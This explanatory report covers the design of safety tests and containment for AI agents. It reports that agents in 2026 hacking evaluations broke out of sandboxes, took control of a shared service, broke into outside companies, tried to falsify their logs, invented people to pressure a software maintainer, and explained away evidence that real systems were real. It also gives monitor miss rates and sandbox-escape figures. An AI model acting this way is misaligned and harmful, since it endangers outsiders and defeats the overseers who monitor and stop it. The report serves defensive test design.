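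One correction is to discard the runs in which the model suspected a test, but this can leave too few to rule out a high failure rate. If a model shows suspicion in 96% of 500 runs and never does harm, only 20 runs remain. Twenty runs without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 14%, compared with below 0.6% for all 500. The remaining runs are also not a random sample. They may be the shortest or simplest ones, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests without saying so.

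### Making replicas more informative

Real data can make a replica more convincing, as in a replay, where the model under test continues a genuine conversation. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how real the conversation looked, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family. Before a model's release, testers have to use conversations with its predecessors, because nobody has real conversations with the new model yet. Real data also stops helping once the test itself begins. In *ShutdownMod*, two AI judges found the developers' sessions fairly natural until the stop request arrived.

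Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognition and repeat the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which such an intervention made a model behave more as it would in ordinary use. If harmful acts become more common after the intervention, the original test probably made the model look safer than it is. An unchanged result is reassuring only if the intervention removed the awareness and changed nothing else.

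Readings of a model's internal activity are uncertain. Anthropic warns that its tool for describing this activity in sentences can produce made-up details, and that another tool gives scores only for single words. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence. Outside testers may also have no access to the model's internals.

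A deliberately weakened sandbox is useful because a tester learns little about whether an agent would escape if it can't. AISI put models in simulated sandboxes of varying strength, with a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without an alarm 45% of the time (about 16% of all runs), compared with less than 15% of the time for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps but missed many of the simpler ones. The 45% would therefore be a poor estimate for a well-built sandbox, and is better evidence about the monitor.

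A weak sandbox can also look like bait. The 64% refusal rate might reflect good judgement or a suspicion that the gap was deliberate, and testers can't tell which from the rate alone. They could make the gap less suspicious by copying mistakes that people really make, such as leaving a password in a settings file, but the rest of the environment would have to be equally convincing.

More realistic replicas are usually more connected to the real world. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A sealed network would have prevented this, but an agent can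 easily notice that it has no internet access.

Testers can make an isolated, simulated network partly realistic by copying real web pages and software packages into it. This works as long as the agent only reads the copies. If it tries to open an account, send a message or fetch a page that nobody copied, the testers have to refuse the request, invent a reply or connect the agent to the real service. A refusal or an invented reply may reveal that the network is a replica, and a real connection puts outsiders at risk.

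## Limited live tests: canary releases, fault injection and drills

Engineers can test the live system instead of a replica, which may differ from it. To limit any damage, they expose only part of the system, watch that part closely and prepare a way to undo the test.

### How a canary release works

Miners once took canaries underground because poisonous gas affects the birds before it affects people. Software engineers borrowed the name for a way of releasing changes, which Google's *Canarying Releases* describes in detail. A typical release goes as follows:

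1. The engineers send a small share of the live traffic, say 5%, to the new version. This share is the canary.
2. The rest of the traffic stays on the old version and serves as the comparison group, or control.
3. The engineers set a stop rule in advance, for example that the canary's error rate must stay within one percentage point of the control's.
4. If the canary breaks the rule, software automatically returns its traffic to the old version.
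5. Otherwise the engineers raise the share in steps and repeat the comparison at each one.

If the new version fails 20% of requests, a full release would give the service a 20% error rate, but a canary release to 5% of traffic would give it only 1%. That rise is hard to see on a graph of all traffic, so the engineers have to plot the two versions separately. They also have to run both at the same time, because if they compared the new version with yesterday's results, they could mistake a change in traffic for a fault in the software.

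The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

### What a small sample can miss

If a fault strikes each request independently with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one request in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in a canary of 100,000 requests. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 requests, in line with the rule of three. For a service with 2 million requests a day, a 5% canary would take three days to handle that many. After a full release, the same fault would affect about 20 requests a day.

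The engineers also have to notice the fault. If one request in 1,000 fails anyway, 100,000 requests produce about 100 ordinary failures, give or take ten, so one more caused by the fault will not trigger a stop rule. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem at Netflix. A fault could stop everyone with a particular brand of television from watching, yet barely change the total number of videos started. Netflix could include more of those viewers in its tests, but it was reluctant to expose more of them to harm.

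The formula also assumes that every request in the sample could trigger the fault. If a fault occurs only under heavy load, p is zero during quiet hours, and a canary run then will miss it however large n is. The same applies to a fault that appears only on 29 February, or only for a kind of customer that the canary leaves out.

This problem is severe for safeguards because they are rarely needed. Suppose a company gives a new version of its network cut-off to 5% of its AI agents. If one agent in the whole company tries to leave its sandbox each year, the canary group will include such an attempt about once in 20 years. A week's trial would show whether the new version stops agents needlessly, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether it stops an escape. To test that, the company has to stage an escape attempt itself.

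### Fault injection at Netflix

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether a system can handle it. Netflix's software relies on fallbacks, which are default responses for when a service fails. For example, if the service that records where a viewer stopped a film fails, the film should still play, though not from that point. Fallbacks, like other error-handling code, rarely run.

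To test this fallback, Netflix makes the service fail for a random 1% of users and compares them with another 1% for whom it works. Each group has its own small set of servers. If the fallback works, both groups should start about the same number of videos. The company's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the engineers built a faster feed that counts video starts every second.

Basiri and colleagues limit the harm in several ways:

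- Software ends the experiment early if it harms too many viewers.
- All experiments running at once can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.
- Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work.
- No experiment runs while engineers are moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

These limits have drawbacks. Experiments run only during office hours miss faults that appear only under evening or weekend traffic. The automatic stop was also hard to tune, because a single device that kept failing could make a whole group look unhealthy. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially, which lets a real problem grow further before the experiment stops.

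The experiments revealed several incorrectly set timeouts and some services that were more essential than their owners had intended, but they missed a real failure. When the engineers made one service return errors, the rest of the system coped. In a later account of the method's limits, the engineers described an incident that the experiment had not imitated, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

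Netflix's software also skips experiments that it predicts will harm viewers, such as those on a service with no fallback. The completed experiments therefore come from the safer part of the system, and their success rate does not apply to the rest.

### Drills at Google and Facebook

Google's disaster drills include people as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes one in which staff simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near the company's headquarters and disconnecting the headquarters too. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, but those were offline. The outage also broke the login system in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their computers.

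The emergency communications plan failed as well. In the first drill, only one person found it and joined the right call. More than 100 people found it in the next drill, but the line could hold only 40 callers. At another site, staff had to buy diesel for backup generators without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

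Engineers review each test in advance and prepare a plan to reverse it, and a central team can intervene while it runs. If they already know that a service would fail, they exempt it from the planned outage but count it as having failed, which is more accurate than leaving it out of the results. Even with these precautions, the drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes a loss of revenue.

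Facebook runs a narrower test more often, moving traffic out of a data centre several times a week as if the centre were failing. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how software moves the traffic in steps and adjusts the pace to keep the other centres healthy. If a service is not in the expected state, the software waits for a person to intervene.

Facebook's first tests covered only web servers, took more than ten hours and caused problems for users. Later, Facebook could move all user traffic out of a data centre in under 40 minutes. It uses the same procedures in real emergencies, so the tests exercise the actual safeguard. By the time of the paper, it had used these procedures in more than 100 outages. In one, a faulty setting crashed a search program throughout a data centre. Alerts came within two minutes and moving the traffic took seven, while finding the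 cause took 20.

Ending a test can be as risky as starting it. In one test, Facebook restored its web traffic before restoring a service the traffic depended on. This caused errors from 55 minutes into the test until an operator restored the service at minute 375. After a real network failure, a storage system began catching up at more than ten times its normal rate, which left too little network capacity for other services.

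*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of such tests, found that several authors had reservations about running them on live systems, but that live tests were generally preferable if the tester could control the fault.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and websites across the network began returning errors, according to a report the company published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

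Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React Server Components, software used to build websites. They were gradually raising the limit on how much of a request's contents the company's firewall could hold for inspection, from 128 KB to 1 MB. During the release they noticed that a tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so they decided to turn it off.

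The kill switch was designed to quickly disable a rule that was causing problems. It had helped in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. Another piece of code, which had contained a mistake for years, then looked for the skipped rule's results. It found none and failed, so visitors received an error instead of the website.

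The order to turn off the tool went through a configuration system that had no gradual release and reached every server within seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to spread and errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

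The fault affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its managed firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP (web) traffic.

The kill switch's earlier successes were no evidence about this fault, because none of them involved an "execute" rule. A canary could have revealed the fault almost immediately, since nearly every request to an affected site failed. If the change had gone first to a representative 1% of servers, the fault would have hit about 0.3% of traffic. Cloudflare already knew the channel was risky, because another change had spread across the whole network on 18 November and caused a longer outage, but the company had not finished introducing gradual releases for such changes.

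A kill switch sometimes has to act everywhere at once, because a rule that blocks legitimate traffic does more harm the longer it runs. The testing tool was not causing such harm, so engineers could have tried its removal in a canary release first. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on reliability, defends kill switches but points out that every such feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. Engineers therefore need to test a kill switch on each kind of rule it may have to disable.

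In 2026 Cloudflare completed a programme of changes after the two outages:

- A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.
- If a server cannot use a new configuration, it keeps the last good one where possible. Otherwise each service has a planned response, either to continue with reduced functions or to stop.
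- Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first.
- Staff have backup ways to get into 18 key services, because their normal security tools run on the same network they might need to repair. More than 200 people practised the emergency procedures on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare believes this work would have prevented both outages. Starting with free customers protects the paying ones, but a fault that depends on a paid feature will not appear until a later stage.

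### When the way back fails

On 4 October 2021 Facebook and its other services, including Instagram and WhatsApp, went offline for about seven hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* explains that an engineer's command to check this capacity during routine maintenance disconnected every data centre. A tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

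Facebook's name servers, which direct browsers to its computers, could then no longer reach the data centres. They automatically withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them, so they became unreachable even though they were still running. Employees could not get into their offices or use the company's security login, which slowed the repair.

Facebook has not disclosed the exact command or the bug, according to Communications of the ACM, so outsiders cannot tell which test would have revealed it. But a tool that blocks commands is fairly easy to test safely, because engineers can send it dangerous commands with nothing connected to carry them out. Veeraraghavan and colleagues had designed their system assuming that a disaster would affect only part of the infrastructure, so moving traffic between data centres could not help here.

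A later incident at Facebook's parent company, Meta, shows the value of having a second way to reverse a change. According to a June 2026 account by @Scale, a staged release confined the damage to one data centre, and engineers moved users' traffic elsewhere. The change had stopped the scheduler, the program that would normally have reversed it, so the engineers had to use separate tools that work without the scheduler.

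### Legal duties to be able to stop AI

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system in operation:

| Law | Who must stop the system, or can order a stop | Main weakness, according to Perez |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a way for human overseers to stop them. Organisations using such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. | No public authority can use the built-in stop |
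| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | The power is spread across the government, with no organisation dedicated to using it |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can require a suspension or recall | The duty begins only with a serious incident |

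None of the 40 fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop or when a system may restart. The EU Act does not require anyone to confirm that a stopped system is no longer running.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. A bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off access, suspend a particular use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents.

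AI developers' policies mostly cover decisions made before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment plans among the elements these policies share. Perez found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not commit the companies to being able to interrupt a model already in use.

OpenAI carried out a partial stop in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

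### Rehearsing an AI shutdown

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes tools that would let responders stop evaluations throughout the company by type of workload, agent type or task, without finding and stopping each one separately. The plan also calls for rules on who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Automated programs would regularly test whether the controls still work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

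Until then, a pause could come an hour after detection even if everyone met their targets. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI wants its new tools to stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively" but gives no time limit, and a drill would need one to have a clear pass mark.

The published exercises mainly test detection. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Researchers from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise shows how quickly staff could stop an agent after an alarm.

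Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer could check part of this by stopping one harmless agent before relying on the switch for the whole account.

A company could likewise run the end-to-end test of its network cut-off as a drill on one live system, after saving the work there. A harmless program would contact a forbidden address, which should belong to the company. The usual expert should be unavailable, as in Google's drills. Staff would time the whole stop, then practise restarting the system. The drill would test people, passwords and communication as well as software, and the worst likely result would be a short interruption.

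### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Anthropic had to carry out a full-scale stop that nobody had planned as a test. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

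The government had pointed to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method and restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July.

The episode showed that Anthropic could withdraw its leading models from all customers at short notice and bring them back gradually. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The episode also showed that Anthropic had no way to block only some users, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone.

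It was a much weaker test of whether anyone could stop a dangerous agent. The order came from outside, so Anthropic's monitors did not have to detect anything, and the models were not resisting shutdown. Perez also points out that the program directing an agent may run on another company's server and keep carrying out instructions the model has already given. One success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% even for withdrawing access.

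### When a small share is not small enough

A limited live test is acceptable only if the harm from each exposure is bounded, someone notices it in time and the engineers can reverse it. For a canary release, the expected harm before the engineers stop it is:

harm = s × v × t × p × h

Here s is the canary's share of the traffic, v the number of requests per hour, t the time in hours until the canary stops, p the chance that a request fails, and h the harm from each failure. If a service receives a million requests an hour, a 5% canary that fails 20% of its requests for six minutes causes 1,000 failures. This may be tolerable if users only have to reload a page.

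Reducing the share makes harm less frequent but does not reduce h. If a single failure could cause a disaster, a 1% canary would make that disaster about 100 times less likely in any given hour than it would be in a full release, but no less severe.

The formula also requires that failures do not spread. OpenAI's agents shared login details on an improvised message board, so one agent's discovery became available to others. A company testing one agent can treat it as a small share of the risk only after isolating it from the rest.

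Testers have to be able to undo the effects of a test as well as roll back the software. The drill with a harmless program meets this condition because its only outside connection goes to an address the company owns. A single capable agent on the open internet could violate the condition by sending data to a stranger.

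## Tests that caused the harm they were meant to prevent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that agents in their own tests had attacked outsiders too. All three organisations were measuring how well the agents could hack, partly to learn what safeguards the models needed. Engineers had caused accidents with safety tests long before, and official inquiries into four of those accidents describe mistakes that recur in the AI cases.

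### Four industrial accidents

At the Browns Ferry nuclear station in Alabama, foam seals filled the gaps where cables passed through the wall of the reactor building. The seals kept air from leaking and were also meant to stop fires from spreading. On 22 March 1975 a worker checked one for leaks by holding a candle beside it and watching the flame. A draught pulled the flame into the gap, and the foam caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators had to cool it with other pumps. Investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that candles had started small fires there before, and that workers had put them out and kept using candles.

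The test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was meant to find out whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after the station lost outside power. The diesel generators would need about a minute to take over. Engineers treated this as an electrical test, so nobody properly reviewed its effects on the reactor. Operators disconnected the emergency core cooling and ran the reactor at 200 megawatts, although the plan called for at least 700. The design was unstable at such low power because extra steam in the core raised the power further. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections attached to the control rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core. The water had been absorbing neutrons, so the shutdown first increased the power there, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

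The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers mainly blamed the operators in 1986. In 1992 they put much more weight on the reactor's design, and reported that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the course of the accident.

A test can also do harm by leaving a safeguard disabled. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the main feedwater pumps stopped on 28 March 1979. The emergency pumps started, but closed valves kept their water from the steam generators until an operator noticed eight minutes later. Staff had closed the same valves two days earlier to test the pumps. The presidential commission on the accident could not establish whether staff had forgotten to reopen the valves or someone had closed them again by mistake. It concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the operators' confusion. The core was damaged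 mainly because a different valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US missile warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack. Simulated data from a test had got into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Staff checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. A false alarm could start the war that the warning system is meant to deter. The Air Force later moved its software testing to a separate site.

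### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products. All the sandboxes could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages, and this became the agents' way out. The dates come from OpenAI:

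| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes on the package service and use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a test take administrator control of the service. A monitor raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service crash. Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service and resume testing. |
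| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the tests, and staff connect its agents with the break-in. |

On 27 June, staff found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but they wrongly decided to continue the test. In July they blocked the flaw that had given agents control, but other agents found a new one within days. The workers at Browns Ferry had made a similar mistake when they put out a small fire and carried on with the same test.

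Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents realised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group to cheat.

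The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as solutions. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their records to see how they had obtained the codes, but it did not. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past this nonexistent check, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks.

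The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two groups may have examined different records, but whether agents can falsify logs is important to anyone who relies on a monitor that reads them.

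Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7–13 July, so they did not assess the warning signs in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted in the text any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and a later search found a fourth. They involved seven runs of hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

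- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
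- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months later. By 30 July it had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

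### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier.

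On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The sandbox was not breached and it protected AISI's own systems as intended, but it was never designed to protect anyone else.

### Causes in common

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed for the test | Filters against hacking; the usual instructions to stay within bounds | Filters against hacking | Filters against hacking |
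| Remaining barrier between agents and outsiders | Network controls, with a shared package service behind them | The partner's network settings | None |
| Tasks without a permitted solution | Probably some of the 198 unsolved tasks | Agents could not reach the intended target in at least two incidents | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Agents' false beliefs | The scorer would read their records | They had no internet access | In some runs, the task required breaking the rules |
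| Discovery | About nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began | Up to about seven months later | About three days after the behaviour began |

Testers had a good reason to remove the filters, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the filters also protected outsiders, and nobody had replaced that protection. OpenAI had also tested its models without the instructions that its public coding tool gives them. In preliminary experiments, restoring those instructions and the tool's software cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. A test of hacking ability could probably keep instructions that tell the model which systems not to attack.

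Anthropic's replays suggested that the missing filters would probably have blocked its three main incidents. By contrast, the cooling system disconnected at Chernobyl could not have prevented the explosion even if it had been left connected.

Impossible tasks are dangerous because agents keep trying different approaches. Lu points out that ordinary software does not change its strategy after failing a test, but an agent can try another tool, search elsewhere or pass the work to another agent, all within one run. The longer the permitted methods fail, the more effort the agent puts into methods that aren't permitted. This doesn't explain every violation, since some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

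A false statement about an agent's surroundings can do harm in a less obvious way. If the instructions say there is no internet and the agent finds a working connection, it has to conclude either that the instructions are wrong or that the connection is fake. Anthropic's models often concluded that the connection was fake, which also allowed them to continue.

According to AISI, a known risk went unaddressed because its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

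### Operational failure or misalignment?

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had acted on false information and had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the newest model decided to stop.

In September Anthropic withdrew this reading. It now blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The newest model's decision to stop looked like luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed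 the moment. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The September assessment did not clear the operators, because Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, concealed evidence or pursued goals beyond their tasks. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and many tried to falsify their records. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff as well as transcripts.

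A similar dispute followed the OpenAI incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI overlooked basic security. But the panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It described the incident as a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

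In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply that the main failure was in corporate oversight. They argue that the panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected established rules on corporate liability.

Both sides have identified real causes. A sealed network would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried. But models also behaved differently in the same environment. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, a gap at least this large against Mythos 5 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In simulated reconstructions, Mythos 5 also behaved much worse than newer models, which is further evidence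 that the model matters.

Tucker and colleagues are right that misalignment does not excuse OpenAI, which trained the models, removed their filters and let the run continue after the June alarm. The dispute matters less for test design than it seems to. Testers run these evaluations to find out what a model will do, so they have to contain it as if it were misaligned.

### Containing a dangerous test

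Several organisations have since published guidance for such tests. NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting, which CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the US government's most detailed advice on securing test sandboxes. In November the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) gave similar advice. Anthropic has adopted its own practices and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them.

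Anthropic's rules start with a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and testers have to verify this before every evaluation. The harmless program from the cut-off drill could run this check, and it would have exposed Anthropic's open connection within seconds. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed it, because they had no direct connection to the internet. Testers therefore also have to list every service the sandbox can reach and find out what each one can reach. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping such indirect channels, including any that agents could use to communicate with each other.

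A second boundary limits the damage if the first fails. Lu proposes nested containment, in which testers may relax safeguards inside an inner sandbox but keep all controls on an outer one. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. The layers have to be independent, because a package service that both trust would offer a way through both.

Testers can ask the model to look for leaks in its sandbox. Under Anthropic's rules, the model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely throughout, and there is no internet connection. Ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox, because an escape attempt can otherwise cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

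These attempts are better at finding leaks than at ruling them out. By the rule of three, 100 supervised attempts without an escape would be consistent with up to 300 escapes in an evaluation of 10,000 runs. It would take 30,000 attempts without an escape to show that the expected number is below one. OpenAI's evaluation in July involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a very small leak could have mattered. A model may also try less hard when asked to escape than when an escape would help it finish a task.

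The tasks need checking too. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each one is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. A tester can do this by running a known solution in the finished environment, which would also reveal whether a target has gone offline. Checking is harder for tasks at the limit of what models can do, because a task that nobody has solved may be impossible or just difficult. A permitted way to give up is especially important for those tasks, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had none that worked.

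Limits should be written as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the second sentence becomes false, but the first still applies. But instructions alone are a weak barrier. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they knew was out of bounds. The Australian guidance warns testers not to rely only on prompts or safeguards built into the model.

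All these measures can fail, so someone or something has to watch the test as it runs. AISI is building monitors that can block an action as it happens, as Anthropic's already do. Lu would sometimes let the test continue when an agent has left the inner sandbox but is still inside the outer one, because testers may learn more by watching where it goes next. They should stop the agent once it could affect real people or systems, exceeds the agreed limits, or does something they can't adequately monitor. The monitor should collect evidence through a one-way channel, so that the agent gets no feedback from it.

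Continuing the test yields better evidence about the agent but leaves the outer boundary as the only protection. This is reasonable only if testers have already checked that boundary by other means, because otherwise they are using a dangerous agent to test the last barrier that contains it.

### Stopping everything an agent started

OpenAI's clean-up shows how much can remain after a stop order. On 20 July, staff ended the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. They also shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July they had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family still in service.

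Files left behind can be as dangerous as running programs. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough to prevent this.

Lu's procedure for a coordinated shutdown deals with both problems:

1. During the test, the system records everything each agent starts, schedules or delegates, along with the permissions used. Agents cannot edit this record.
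2. When a stop condition is met, the controller disables any task that would start in response to the shutdown. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes it over.
3. The controller stops the agents and their programs, cancels pending tasks and withdraws access.
4. It disables saved instructions and altered settings that could restart the work.
5. An independent verifier checks that nothing is left, and records what it checked.

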